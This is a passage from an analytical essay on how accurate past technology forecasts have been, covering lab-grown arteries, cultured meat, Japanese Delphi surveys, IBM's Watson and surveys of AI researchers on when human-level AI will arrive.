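The FDA's review took up only about 4 percent of the time between the pig experiments and approval. Humacyte applied in December 2023 and received approval a year later, four months after the agency's deadline. Most of the second stage was spent recruiting, treating and following up patients.

Niklason's forecast of 10 to 20 years looks fairly good beside these dates. If she spoke in about 2000, she was predicting 2010 to 2020, and the first patients received vessels in that period. The approval for injured limbs came about five years after 2020. But she had been discussing heart bypasses and dialysis, and neither use had been approved by November 2026, so her forecast for them was at least six years too early.

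The forecast in Nautilus looked only three or four years ahead and missed by more than that. Symvess went on sale seven years after 2017, and dialysis patients were still waiting nine years after 2017. The forecast was conditional on the trials succeeding, so it was not literally wrong. But the magazine published it when the vessels had just reached patients and the hardest part seemed to be over, although almost half of the process leading to approval remained.

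Sales have been far below the predicted market. Humacyte sold $1.4 million worth of Symvess in 2025 (Humacyte, 2026), less than 1 percent of even a $200 million market. The comparison is a little unfair, because Niklason's estimate included heart and dialysis patients, whom the company cannot yet supply.

Growth was faster in 2026. In its November results, Humacyte (2026) reported sales of $1.0 million for the third quarter, up from $0.4 million in the second, and said 49 hospitals had placed orders. The vessels sold that quarter cost $0.6 million to make, less than they sold for. But the company also spent $0.8 million, mostly on royalties and an underused factory, and $14.1 million on research. Even if it had no other costs, quarterly sales would have to be about 14 times as high to pay for the research.

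The company's short-term forecasts have been more reliable. In March 2026 it expected to apply for approval for use in dialysis and to start a first human trial in heart bypass by the end of the year. It opened the first trial site in November, and Humacyte (2026) announced on November 19 that it had submitted the application. The company largely controlled both steps, unlike trial results or hospitals' orders.

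The three tissues ran into trouble at different stages. Engineered skin passed its trials, but its makers could not earn enough from it in time. The bladder failed in its trial. Annabi and colleagues blame the high cost of scaling up production for "numerous corporate closures" across the field. O'Connor pointed to the gap between laboratory work and clinical trials, where funding for promising products often runs out. A company that cannot sell one product may also be unable to pay for trials of the next.

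### A forecast of batch production

In March 2005 Cui Zhanfeng, an engineer at Oxford University, said that tissues such as bone, muscle, blood vessel "or even nerve" could be "batch-produced" in another 10 or 15 years, between 2015 and 2020, according to a Chinese news report quoted in Fight Aging!'s *More Tissue Engineering Timelines*. He warned that researchers still had to solve problems with cell sources, scaffolds, large-scale growth and rejection.

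Cui's forecast for blood vessels was about right if "batch production" meant making them in quantity. In 2019, Hoffman and colleagues described Humacyte's vessel as an off-the-shelf product that had been through a mid-stage trial. If Cui meant vessels that hospitals could buy, the forecast was four years too early.

The forecast is harder to score for bone. Hoffman and colleagues list an approved product, INFUSE, which is a collagen sponge with a protein that makes the patient's body form bone. Factories can make it in batches, but it contains no grown tissue, and the FDA approved it in 2002, before Cui made his forecast. Surgeons had no comparable supply of factory-grown muscle or nerve by 2020 and still have none in 2026, so his forecast for those tissues was at least six years too early.

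## Company forecasts of cultured meat on sale

Cultured meat is grown from animal cells in a vessel instead of in an animal. It only has to be safe and taste right, unlike muscle for a patient, which has to contract, connect to nerves and last for years. According to Rethink Priorities' *AI and Cultivated Meat*, companies take a small sample of cells from an animal, choose cells that keep dividing, and multiply them in a tank of nutrient liquid called a bioreactor. Cells for a nugget can float in the stirred liquid, which avoids most of the problem of getting oxygen into thick tissue, but a steak still needs a scaffold.

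Flynn (2026), in *Sunday Edition*, recalls that Winston Churchill predicted in 1931 that people would grow chicken breasts and wings separately instead of raising whole birds. Churchill titled his essay "Fifty Years Hence", which points to about 1981, almost 40 years before anyone sold such meat. In 2013 Mark Post, a professor at Maastricht University, presented the first cultured burger, which cost $325,000, according to Yaman, in *Is Cultivated Meat For Real?*

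### How Rethink Priorities counted the forecasts

The journalist Alexis Madrigal noticed that whenever cultured meat was in the news, reporters asked an expert when it would reach supermarkets. The Dish's *The Latest In Hamburger Technology, Ctd* (2013) quotes his suspicion that the dates were always far enough away that nobody would check them. He charted the predictions, and in 2021 he and three colleagues published a larger chart, with 186 entries, in the magazine Mother Jones.

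Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works partly on animal welfare, scored the predictions on the chart. Companies had made most of them, and a handful of researchers had made the rest. In *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, Dullaghan added 11 predictions from the group Animal Charity Evaluators and 76 that he had found himself, for a total of 273. He had not searched systematically and thought the collection was probably not representative. Few of the predictions included a probability, so he could only judge them right or wrong.

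| Forecasts | Resolved | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects, 2021 | 84 | 9 | 75 |
| On the market or in supermarkets, 2021 | 65 | 9 | 56 |
| On the market or in supermarkets, January 2022 | 90 | 10 | 80 |

The last row comes from an update to *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*. Every wrong forecast about the market was too early. The share of correct forecasts fell from 14 percent in 2021 to 11 percent after the update.

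The 2021 figures do not quite add up. Dullaghan published a total of 75 wrong forecasts, made up of 52 about the market, three about price, and 20 about mass production or other kinds of meat. He later corrected the 52 to 56, which would bring the total to 79. The difference hardly changes the share of forecasts that were right.

In 2021, 189 of the 273 predictions were still open. Only 18 of the 113 open forecasts about reaching the market were for dates more than five years ahead, so bias from distant dates was not the main problem with the tally. Most of the 113 were recent and concerned particular companies or meats other than chicken.

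### Some of the rulings

In December 2018 Aleph Farms, an Israeli company, said that its product would not be commercially available for at least two years. The same month, it said it expected its steak to be ready to sell within two years. Two years passed without a sale, so Dullaghan judged the first forecast correct and the second wrong. Most people who heard either statement would have expected a steak in about 2021, and Dullaghan acknowledged that he had judged the first one literally.

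He also took Post literally when Post said in 2017 that he was "at least three years" from selling a product. If we count that statement and Aleph Farms' first one as misses, only seven of the 65 resolved forecasts were right. A third "at least" statement was more accurate. In 2010 unnamed scientists expected the public to wait at least another five to ten years, and the first sale came ten years later.

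Dullaghan's count includes both correct and incorrect forecasts by Eat Just, a Californian company then known as JUST. Its chief executive promised cultured meat on shelves by the end of 2018, and in 2019 the company promised a chicken nugget in Asia that year. Both forecasts were wrong. In December 2020 it announced that it would sell the nugget that week, and it did. That announcement has the same weight in the count as a correct forecast made years ahead, although the company already had approval and largely controlled the date.

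A count of right and wrong forecasts also doesn't show how large the misses were. In August 2009 Jason Matheny of New Harvest, a charity that funds research on cultured meat, thought companies could commercialise minced products within ten years. The first sale came 16 months after that period ended. In 2006 the scientist Paul Kosnik thought a processed product was attainable within five years if there was enough funding, and the first sale came more than nine years after his date. Each counts as one wrong forecast, though counting Kosnik's as wrong is rather harsh because he made it conditional on funding.

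### A first sale, a shop and an ordinary price

The first sale took place in Singapore on December 19, 2020. The restaurant 1880, in a private members' club, charged about $17 for two dishes of Eat Just's nuggets, which were about 70 percent cultured chicken. Eat Just lost money on them. Volunteers for Rethink Priorities twice tried and failed to order the nuggets for delivery, and the restaurant told them it had ten portions a week. By October 2021 it had stopped offering the nuggets because of production delays.

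Sales in the United States began in summer 2023, after federal regulators authorised chicken from two Californian companies, and two restaurants briefly served it. As of April 2026, no cultured meat was being produced for sale in the country, according to a legislative tracker cited in Ojo's *8 States Now Ban Lab-Grown Meat*. Opeyemi's *Lab-Grown Meat Is Hitting Grocery Shelves* reports that the first American shop to sell a cultured product was a supermarket in Berkeley, which sold packs of eight meatballs at $13.99 for one day, November 1, 2025. The meatballs were made of plant protein with cultured pork fat, so they were not purely cultured meat.

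The table shows how much the choice of event changes the error in years. A plus sign means the forecast was too early.

| Forecast | Date | First sale anywhere (2020) | First US sale (2023) | Wide sale in US supermarkets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosnik, 2006 | 2011 | +9 | +12 | At least +15 |
| Matheny, 2009 | 2019 | +1 | +4 | At least +7 |
| Memphis Meats, 2016 | 2021 | Met by another company | +2 | At least +5 |
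| Unnamed scientists, 2016 | 2026 or later | −6 or more | −3 or more | Open |
| Post, 2013 | 2033 | −13 | −10 | Open |

The scientists' forecast comes from Fortune's *The future of food* (2016), which reported that they expected no commercial sale for "another 10 or more years". Post gave Reuters his forecast of 20 years when he presented the burger. Dullaghan did not record any market forecast as too late, but both of these were too late if the Singapore nuggets count as a commercial product. Under the stricter test of wide sale in supermarkets, neither has failed.

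Post also moved his date much earlier. In 2013 he gave Reuters a date of 2033, but in 2014 he thought a commercially viable product was achievable within seven years, by 2021. By then he had become involved with Mosa Meat, a company that hoped to sell the meat, but he may also have meant a smaller market than Reuters did.

No forecast of an ordinary price for cultured meat has come true. Smithsonian Magazine reported that Memphis Meats' chicken cost about $9,000 a pound. In March 2018 the company was aiming for $3 to $4 a pound by 2021, which meant cutting the cost by more than 99.9 percent. The company, now called Upside Foods, had not sold anything by 2021.

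### The forecasts that were open in 2021

Many of the forecasts that were still open can now be checked. In spring 2022, Mother Jones' *Food for Thought There Will Be Blood* reported that several start-ups had vowed to start selling cultured meat that year if regulators approved. Singapore was still the only country that had approved it, and no second company is known to have started selling it in 2022. In 2017, Post predicted that prices would fall to a level acceptable to the broader public between 2023 and 2025, which was also too early.

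Of the 28 forecasts of price parity with ordinary meat, three had failed by 2021, and most of the others named years from 2024 to 2031. Those for 2024 and 2025 have also failed, and the later ones are still open. Forecasts that a particular company would sell a product somewhere have probably done better. Seinkmane (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"*, counted at least eight approved products. Finding out how many of these sales forecasts were right would require a new check of each company's dates.

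Some commenters on the study wondered whether the forecasters had been unlucky because of the pandemic. One suggested that it had delayed Eat Just's nugget, then withdrew the example because the company had promised the nugget for 2019, before the pandemic. The explanation is more plausible for forecasts of 2020 and 2021, but a year or two of disruption cannot explain why supermarkets still do not routinely sell the meat in 2026.

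Political bans cannot explain the early misses either, because the first American ones, in Florida and Alabama, were not passed until 2024, but they do matter for forecasts that are still open. By 2026, eight states with about a fifth of the American population had banned sales, three of them temporarily. Italy and Hungary also had bans, and the European Union had not approved any cultured meat. In October, Protein Report's *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court had upheld Florida's ban.

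Funding has also fallen. The Good Food Institute (GFI), which promotes alternatives to conventional meat, reported in *State of the Industry* that cultured meat and seafood companies raised $73.9 million in 2025, about half the 2024 figure. Rethink Priorities reports that Believer Meats had US approval and a factory able to make 12,000 tonnes a year but went bankrupt in December 2025, allegedly owing $34 million for building work. Forecasts have become more cautious. In January 2026, US News & World Report's *States Try to Snuff Out Lab-Grown Meat Before It Really Starts* suggested that the meat could be widely available in American supermarkets in 10 to 15 years, or between 2036 and 2041.

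### Forecasts or appeals to investors

Readers of *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* disagreed about what the count meant. One expected companies' public dates to be too early, because optimism attracts the money, staff and press attention a company needs, and founders are not aiming for accuracy. On this view, we can infer little from the record about what the founders privately believed. The record still helps investors and charities decide how far to trust the next announcement, whatever the founder's motive.

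Others offered explanations in which the forecasters could have been sincere. A former cultured-meat scientist thought the technical problems were much harder than most people knew or cared to admit. Another commenter suspected wishful thinking, because many people in the field regard factory farming as a moral catastrophe. Anders Sandberg, a futurist, suggested that pessimists rarely publish dates, because people who think a technology is impossible or irrelevant don't answer questions about when it will arrive. Madrigal's description of reporters turning to experts during bursts of publicity makes this plausible. Sandberg added that the forecasters might be wrong about the speed of progress but right about where it would lead.

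GFI has argued that a room of stem-cell biologists in 2015 would have laughed at the prospect of an approved product by 2021. That audience is imagined, and its doubts, like those about Watson inside IBM, include no dated forecasts to score. The 2016 forecast that Fortune reported is some real evidence of caution outside the companies. But people with a stake in cultured meat did not always forecast badly. Bruce Friedrich, GFI's founder, predicted in March 2018 that products would be available at a high price within two to three years, and the Singapore sale came after two years and nine months.

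The former scientist also doubted that cultured meat was unusual, and wanted comparisons with plant-based meat, rockets and fuel from algae. Another commenter warned against singling out the field without such a comparison. That is a fair objection to calling cultured-meat companies worse forecasters than other companies, but most of their forecasts were still wrong. A fair comparison would also need forecasts that looked a similar number of years ahead and made the same distinction between a first sale and a normal market.

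### A panel with less to gain

For *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050*, Rethink Priorities next paid five highly ranked Metaculus forecasters and one cultured-meat scientist to forecast how much cultured meat companies would sell, a figure that one restaurant launch cannot change much. In autumn 2021, each had up to 15 hours to answer 29 questions without seeing the others' answers. Only meat made mostly of animal cells counted, and the forecasts assumed that no transformative AI would arrive first.

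| Tonnes sold in a year | By end of 2031 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 | 15% | 22% | 46% |
| More than 1 million | 3% | 9% | 31% |
| More than 10 million | Not asked | 3% | 18% |
| More than 50 million | Not asked | Not asked | 9% |

The world produces about 545 million tonnes of meat and seafood a year. Even if companies made one tonne of cultured meat in 2021, more than Rethink Priorities thought they did, output would have to more than triple every year to reach 100,000 tonnes in 2031. The panel's figures were well below projections from the consultancies McKinsey, BCG and AT Kearney. GFI had no official forecast, but suggested production could reach millions of tonnes in 10 to 15 years if it grew like other industrial biotechnologies.

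Panellists disagreed about whether engineers could turn feed into meat better than an animal does. One called the animal a "pretty well-optimized bioreactor" already, while a more optimistic panellist thought people could eventually replicate anything nature does. The panel also disagreed about how far to trust a 2020 cost analysis by the engineer David Humbird, who doubted that producers could find cheap enough amino acids, and about whether cultured meat was more like solar panels or nuclear fusion.

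The table does not show how far apart the panellists' forecasts were. Rethink Priorities converted each of the six probabilities to odds and took the geometric mean, which is the sixth root of the product of the odds. For two people who say 10 and 50 percent, the odds are 1/9 and 1, the geometric mean is 1/3, and the pooled probability is 25 percent instead of the simple average of 30. Manheim and Seinkmane (2025) point out in their review, *Rethinking the future of cultured meat*, that two panellists gave more than 40 percent to sales above 50 million tonnes. The pooled figure was 9 percent, so the other four must have averaged less than 4 percent by the same method. A simple average of all six would have been about 16 percent or more.

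Manheim, an economist and forecaster, also pointed out that the panel had no chance to discuss its answers and that a table in its reference material overstated one ingredient's cost a thousandfold. He thought the questions neglected luxury products, which can make money at small volumes and pay for later improvements, as expensive electric cars did. Like the panel, he did not expect sales to reach 100,000 tonnes by 2031, but he considered its 46 percent probability for 2051 far too low. He added that the pessimistic forecasts had reduced charitable funding, which might have helped them come true.

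One of the panel's side forecasts already looks too cautious. The panel gave a 52 percent chance that more than 250 researchers would be working on cultured meat in 2036, and Seinkmane, a biologist in the field, reported that the number had passed 250 by 2025. On the other hand, the published questions covered protests and consumer surveys but not bans, which have since closed several markets.

Sales are still a tiny fraction of the panel's lowest threshold. Vow, an Australian company that makes cultured pâté and foie gras at around $100 a kilogram, claimed in 2025 that it could produce more than a tonne a week. Reaching 100,000 tonnes a year would take about 1,900 producers making 52 tonnes each.

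## Why some forecasts were too early and others too late

The table lists the main dated forecasts, oldest first, and omits those that are still open. Where a forecaster gave a range of years, the error is measured from the end of the range.

| Forecast | Made | Method | Date given | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1964 | Delphi panel at RAND | 1990 | Probably the 2020s | Too early by 30 years or more |
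| Chemicals make the body regrow organs | 1964 | Delphi panel at RAND | 2000–2020 | Not yet | Too early by at least 6 years |
| A working human heart | 1998 | Researcher seeking funds | 2008 | Not yet | Too early by at least 18 years |
| Grown arteries for heart bypass or dialysis | About 2000 | Researcher's judgement | 2010–2020 | Not yet approved for either | Too early by at least 6 years |
| AI passes a GCSE | 2005 | Two editors at BT | 2008–2012 | Early 2020s | Too early by about 10 years |
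| Organs printed from cells | 2005 | Two editors at BT | 2013–2017 | Not yet | Too early by at least 9 years |
| A computer wins at *Jeopardy!* | 2006 | IBM feasibility study | 2009–2011 | January 2011 | None |
| Watson's first medical products | 2011 | Company announcement | 2012–2013 | Early 2013 | None |
| Watson earns $10 billion a year | 2013 | Chief executive's goal | 2023 | Almost certainly missed | Too early by at least 3 years |
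| Cultured meat on sale | 2013 | Researcher's judgement | 2033 | First sale in 2020 | Too late by 13 years |
| AI writes a good history essay | 2016 | Survey of AI researchers | 2026 | About 2023 | Too late by about 3 years |
| AI matches the best Putnam entrants | 2016 | Survey of AI researchers | 2050 | Similar contest in 2025 | Too late by about 25 years |
| A robot folds laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | Survey of AI researchers | Early 2022 | Robots far slower that year | Too early |
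| AI scores 50.3 percent on MATH | 2021 | Paid forecasters | About May 2025 | June 2022 | Too late by about 3 years |

Eight of the fourteen forecasts were too early, four were too late and two were about right. Prominent cases like these are not a fair sample, so the totals mean little. The computing forecasts that were too late all date from 2016 or after and concern tasks that language models learned in the 2020s. The older computing forecasts were too early or about right. Nearly all the forecasts about living tissue were too early. The exception, Mark Post's date for cultured meat, counts as too late only if nuggets served in a restaurant are enough to fulfil it.

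### Scores for whole lists

Scoring every item on a long list is a better test of whether the field explains the errors. In 1967 the futurist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts from industry and universities rated each forecast on a five-point scale. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communication were right. In each of the eight other fields listed in the abstract, including health and biotechnology, half or fewer were right. The experts gave some of their best ratings to satellite broadcasts into homes and the business use of computers, and some of their worst to human hibernation.

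In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) thought Albright's method was reasonable but the result was hard to interpret. The experts accepted about 45 percent of the 100 forecasts. Nobody had polled other informed people in 1967, so there is no way to tell whether 45 percent was better than ordinary guesswork. The experts also disagreed widely about vague items, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

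Muehlhauser also worked out how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. Kahn and Wiener published a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds from 1 to 5 to 5 to 1 are probabilities from 17 to 83 percent, so they must have given each item on the main list more than 83 percent. If they gave every item 90 percent and 45 percent came true, their Brier score is 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50 percent.

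Like the yearly predictions in the State of AI Report, the items on this list could be wrong only by being too early. An innovation that arrived in 1970 instead of 1999 still counted as right. Albright's result therefore shows that Kahn and Wiener overestimated progress in computing less often than in other fields, but it doesn't show whether they underestimated it.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar gap. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from 1990s writings and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for forecasts about gathering and handling information, and 0.65 for those about weapons, armour and vehicles. A gap this large would arise by chance in about one in 230 samples if half-true forecasts count as right,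 and about one in 30 if they count as wrong.

The scoring was generous in counting a forecast as true once a tested prototype existed anywhere in the world, even if no army had adopted it. But it was also strict, because the scientists gave their scores at least two years before 2020, when some of the misses still had time to come true. Kott and Perconti thought a more serious weakness was that they had not counted technologies that arrived but that nobody on their list had forecast.

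Kott and Perconti contrast their score of 0.76 with a study by Fye and colleagues, which found that only 14 percent of forecasts more than ten years ahead were successful. The scoring rules probably explain much of the difference. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30 percent of the forecast's length either way, so a 1995 forecast for 2020 would have to come true between mid-2012 and mid-2027. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, the same forecast would be correct even if the machine had appeared in 1998, 22 years before the forecast date.

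Japan has an unusually long record of forecasts. Its government has surveyed experts on hundreds of possible developments about every five years since 1971, using two rounds of Delphi questionnaires. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that later experts judged about 70 percent of the topics in the first five surveys to have come true at least in part. *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), by the Japanese research institute 未来工学研究所, checked 1,596 topics from the 1990s and 2001 and also found about 70 percent.

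Most of that 70 percent is partial credit. After about 20 years, judges rated 28 percent of the first survey's topics fully realised and 36 percent partly realised, according to 未来工学研究所's *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011). For the fifth survey, the figures were 10 and 58 percent. Judges could be very lenient in giving partial credit. By the end of 2009, they had given it to a topic predicting that human efforts would help to balance the earth's heat budget.

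The topics that the judges noticed had come early were mostly biological. They did not compare predicted years with actual ones, because the actual year was often hard to establish. In the 1992 survey, experts had dated 46 life-science topics later than 2010, and by the end of 2009 the judges considered 29 of them at least partly realised. In energy and in space, only one or two such distant topics had come early. One of the early topics was preparing transplantable cells that could do an organ's work, which the experts had expected in 2020.

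Cloning provides firmer evidence because it does not depend on partial credit. Experts answering Japan's sixth survey expected the cloning of livestock from body cells in 2015. Scientists in Scotland announced Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997, just after the experts had finished, so the forecast was about 18 years too late. The same surveys also contain forecasts that were too early. Experts in the 1977 survey expected a way to stop cancer from spreading by 1993, those in the 1992 survey expected one by 2007 or 2011, and those in the 2010 survey expected one by 2023.

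Biologists have sometimes been badly surprised by success, and software has sometimes disappointed people. The 1992 survey predicted methods for quickly removing the errors from large programs by 2009, but judges found none. The lists support the claim that forecasts about computing and information come true on time more often than others, but not the claim that forecasts about computing are usually too late.

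Expertise does not explain the errors well either. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what had happened since and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. People who knew the specific field did no better than others, and predictions of a technology's effects did significantly worse than predictions of the technology itself. *Should we trust the oracle?* (Kreling, 1977) revisited the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast, whose dates had proved too optimistic, and found many of them disillusioned with the whole project.

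### Trends and quick tests

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and found very few studies that can isolate what makes them accurate. So any explanation has to rest on comparing cases that differ in several ways at once.

Albright's explanation was that anyone in 1967 could see computers and communications becoming more capable and cheaper, and could extend the trend. IBM's forecast for the quiz fits this explanation, since growing computing power was one of the team's three reasons for thinking it could win.

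RAND's forecast of an IQ machine counts against Albright's explanation. Computers were improving quickly in 1964 too, but a panel could predict their speed without knowing how much speed or what kind of program an IQ test required. Trends can also change. The forecasters of 2021 could extend earlier MATH scores, but their date was still about three years too late. The evidence supports Albright's explanation where progress follows a measured trend. It explains why some forecasts are accurate, but not why others are too early or too late, because forecasts that extend a trend will be too late if the trend speeds up and too early if it slows down.

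Even in computing, forecasters may all fail to chart the important change. *Taking apart the roads ahead* describes how Bill Gates, then head of Microsoft, published a book in 1995 about the future of computing and had to rewrite it the next year to explain why the company had reorganised its software business around the internet.

A second explanation is that some attempts can be tested more quickly and cheaply than others. Ferrucci's team tested Watson on fresh clues every two weeks, while Humacyte spent about 11 years testing its artery in patients. A forecaster thinking about the laboratory can easily overlook the years that slow tests add. The artery's history shows exactly where those years went, which is fairly good evidence that slow tests make forecasts of medical use too early.

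Forecasts may also be too late when researchers can test ideas quickly, because they can improve a promising method many times before outsiders notice. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and two cases don't fit it. RAND's machine failed to appear for decades, although researchers could test programs quickly throughout that time. Dolly was cloned long before the forecast date for cloning, even though tests were slow because a sheep's pregnancy lasts about five months.

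### Obstacles that must all fall

The arithmetic that made a ten-year organ unlikely, even if each scientific advance was probable, also applies to the stages between a laboratory and a sale. Suppose a grown tissue has to pass four of them: a working version in the laboratory, a successful trial, approval and factory production. If each has a 70 percent chance of being on time, and no stage makes up for a delay in another, the chance that all four are on time is:

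0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24, or 24 percent

For an even chance overall, each stage would need a probability of about 84 percent.

People tend not to do this multiplication. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, in which people estimating how long a project will take imagine their plan going well and pay too little attention to how long similar projects took. Michael Sefton's plan for a heart in ten years is a good example, because no earlier project had produced a complex organ. Laura Niklason listed her unsolved problems along with her date, and her forecast for the artery was much closer.

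Watson relied on more than 100 techniques, and IBM still won within the time it had allowed because those techniques did not all have to succeed. If one way of scoring answers worked badly, Watson lost a little accuracy, and the team could add another. An organ needs every essential part, so even one with excellent muscle dies without a blood supply.

The calculation also assumes that the stages are independent. If all four depend on the same advance, and that advance has a 70 percent chance of coming in time, the chance of completing all four is 70 percent instead of 24. Something like this happened with school essays, professional exams and contest mathematics. They looked like separate problems in 2016, but better general language models then made rapid progress on all of them. Researchers who had treated them as separate would have given dates that were too late.

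This explanation accounts for errors in both directions. The evidence for it is good for tissue, where no project can avoid the limit on oxygen or the stages of medical approval. For AI it is only plausible, because nobody recorded how the researchers surveyed in 2016 arrived at their dates. Obstacles are also much easier to count after a project has finished than before.

### Motives, wording and money

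People who gain from predicting an early date tend to predict one. Companies made most of the forecasts about when cultured meat would go on sale, and nearly nine in ten of those that had come due by January 2022 were too early. Sefton's first date was partly a bid for attention. But RAND's panellists had no machine to sell, and their date was still decades too early. The forecasters who predicted MATH scores could win money for accuracy, yet they made one of the largest errors on record for a one-year forecast.

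Motive is only a plausible explanation for the cultured-meat record, since sincere optimism could also have produced it. More generally, most long-range forecasters had little reason to care about accuracy, according to Muehlhauser's 2019 review. Even for the best-known studies he examined, he found no sign that anyone connected with them had gone back to check the forecasts.

A loosely worded forecast, such as Post's, can count as too early or too late depending on how it is read. Muehlhauser gives similar examples from 1964. One predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, and whether it was right depends on how accurate a reliable forecast must be. Kott and Perconti's forecasters averaged 0.76, but 89 percent when their forecasts were judged on whether they had pointed to a field where research was still active and making progress.

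Wording affects how a forecast is scored, but it cannot explain every large error. The MATH forecast specified a test, a number and a date and was still far off.

The last explanation is that projects differ in how much money and effort they attract. Sefton's group never raised the $5 billion it wanted, and no large company tried to build a program for Angry Birds. But MD Anderson spent heavily on Watson, and Believer Meats spent heavily on a factory, and neither succeeded.

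The Japanese judges recorded why topics had failed, and their records are the closest thing to systematic evidence on the role of money. In medicine and health, they blamed technical problems for more than 75 percent of the failures. Cost was a major obstacle in energy, transport and construction, and sometimes the most common one. In the fourth and fifth surveys, about 30 percent of the failed topics had lost out to another technology. A lack of money is therefore a plausible reason for some of the delay in growing organs but probably not the main one, although nobody can test what Sefton's $5 billion would have achieved.

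Some forecasts failed for reasons that had little to do with science or money. Respondents to the 1992 survey expected that by 2001 Japanese surgeons would transplant organs almost as often as surgeons in Europe and the United States. The operations already existed, and the judges attributed the failure to social problems.

### Watson in medicine and engineered skin

IBM's forecasts for Watson were less accurate in medicine than on television, so computing being easier to forecast than biology can't be the whole explanation. In medicine, IBM correctly predicted when the first products would go on sale, a date it largely controlled, but it missed its revenue goal, and its partners' hopes for cancer treatment were not met. The computer was much the same, but its answers were much harder to check, and IBM was by then trying to sell something. Its record in medicine fits Wise's finding that people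 predict a technology better than they predict its effects.

Engineered skin avoided several of the usual obstacles. It is thin, and doctors could see within weeks whether a graft had worked. Apligraf won approval 17 years after Eugene Bell reported skin grafts on rats, whereas Niklason's artery took more than 25 years from the experiments on pigs, and no grown heart has reached a patient. These tissues differ from one another at least as much as they differ from computer programs. The number of obstacles and the speed of testing explain the order in which they arrived better than the fact that they are biological.

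Lab-grown skin is a weaker test of forecasting because hardly anyone seems to have published a predicted date for it before its approval in 1998. It shows only that a grown tissue can arrive fairly soon.

Two cases are not enough to separate the effect of testing speed from that of the forecasters' motives, because both changed when IBM moved from the quiz show to hospitals. But the cases do show that the field alone is too crude an explanation for why some forecasts were too early and others too late.

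### Forgotten and unwritten forecasts

People remember striking forecasting failures. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* mentions predictions of underwater cities and commuting by helicopter, which never came true. It also mentions that Ken Olsen, a leading figure in the development of minicomputers, doubted a technology that succeeded. Muehlhauser found that most arguments about long-range forecasting rested on striking examples, with optimists listing forecasts that look prescient and pessimists listing ones that look foolish.

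Less striking failures can be forgotten. According to *Taking apart the roads ahead*, this often happens to bad predictions about information technology, which would make the record in computing look better than it was. Forecasters also have little reason to revisit their old work. Hines did so in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, which reviews 107 forecasts for 2025 that he and two colleagues had published in 1997, but he graded them himself, and somewhat generously. One forecast was that energy use per person in advanced countries would be a third lower than in 1990. Hines wrote that this would not happen if present trends continued, but still marked it "on track".

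The people who publish dates may also be more optimistic than those who don't. *Futurism's Track Record* gives its writer's impression that respectable opinion nearly always underestimates what technology will make possible, while futurists judge the possibilities better but expect them too soon. Nobody has tested this systematically. If it is right, the written record contains too many early dates because, as Sandberg said about cultured meat, pessimists rarely publish theirs. The doubters inside IBM, for example, left no dates that can be compared with what happened.

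Whole subjects can drop out of the record in the same way. 岸本 and 富澤 (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched every Japanese survey for topics that mention artificial intelligence. They found 14 in the 1992 survey, one in 2005, none among the 832 topics of 2010, 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025. Some topics may have described AI in other words, but the organisers had almost stopped asking about it in the decade before its fastest progress. If they had asked in 2010, experts might well have given dates that were far too late, and that survey would now be among the best evidence that people underestimate computers.

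## What the record implies for forecasts of advanced AI

In 1958 the computing pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in May 1997, 29 years after their deadline. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual work, are harder to score because forecasters define AGI differently and no single contest would show that it had been achieved.

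In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third placed it 15 to 25 years away. People often cite this as evidence that AGI is always 20 years away. They also reported that experts and laypeople gave similar dates, but Katja Grace, who led the 2016 survey of AI researchers, traced that result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The predictions were public statements that used different definitions, and people who had no date to offer are missing from the data.

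Surveys do not fit the saying well, because researchers put human-level AI about 45 years ahead in 2016 and 18 years ahead in late 2024. Their forecasts also can't be scored yet. Zhang and colleagues knew of 19 surveys by 2022, the first from 1972, and every group's combined date was later than 2030.

Researchers now expect AI to reach a much harder goal at about the time they once expected it to reach an easier one, a change that comparing the dates alone can hide. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a reposted paper about a survey from 2012 and 2013, gives an even chance around 2040 to 2050 of a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical person. Researchers surveyed in late 2024 said 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

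### Where the forecasts stand

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, published the fourth round of its survey of AI researchers in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The answers date from December 2024, more than a year and a half before publication. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to compile its list.

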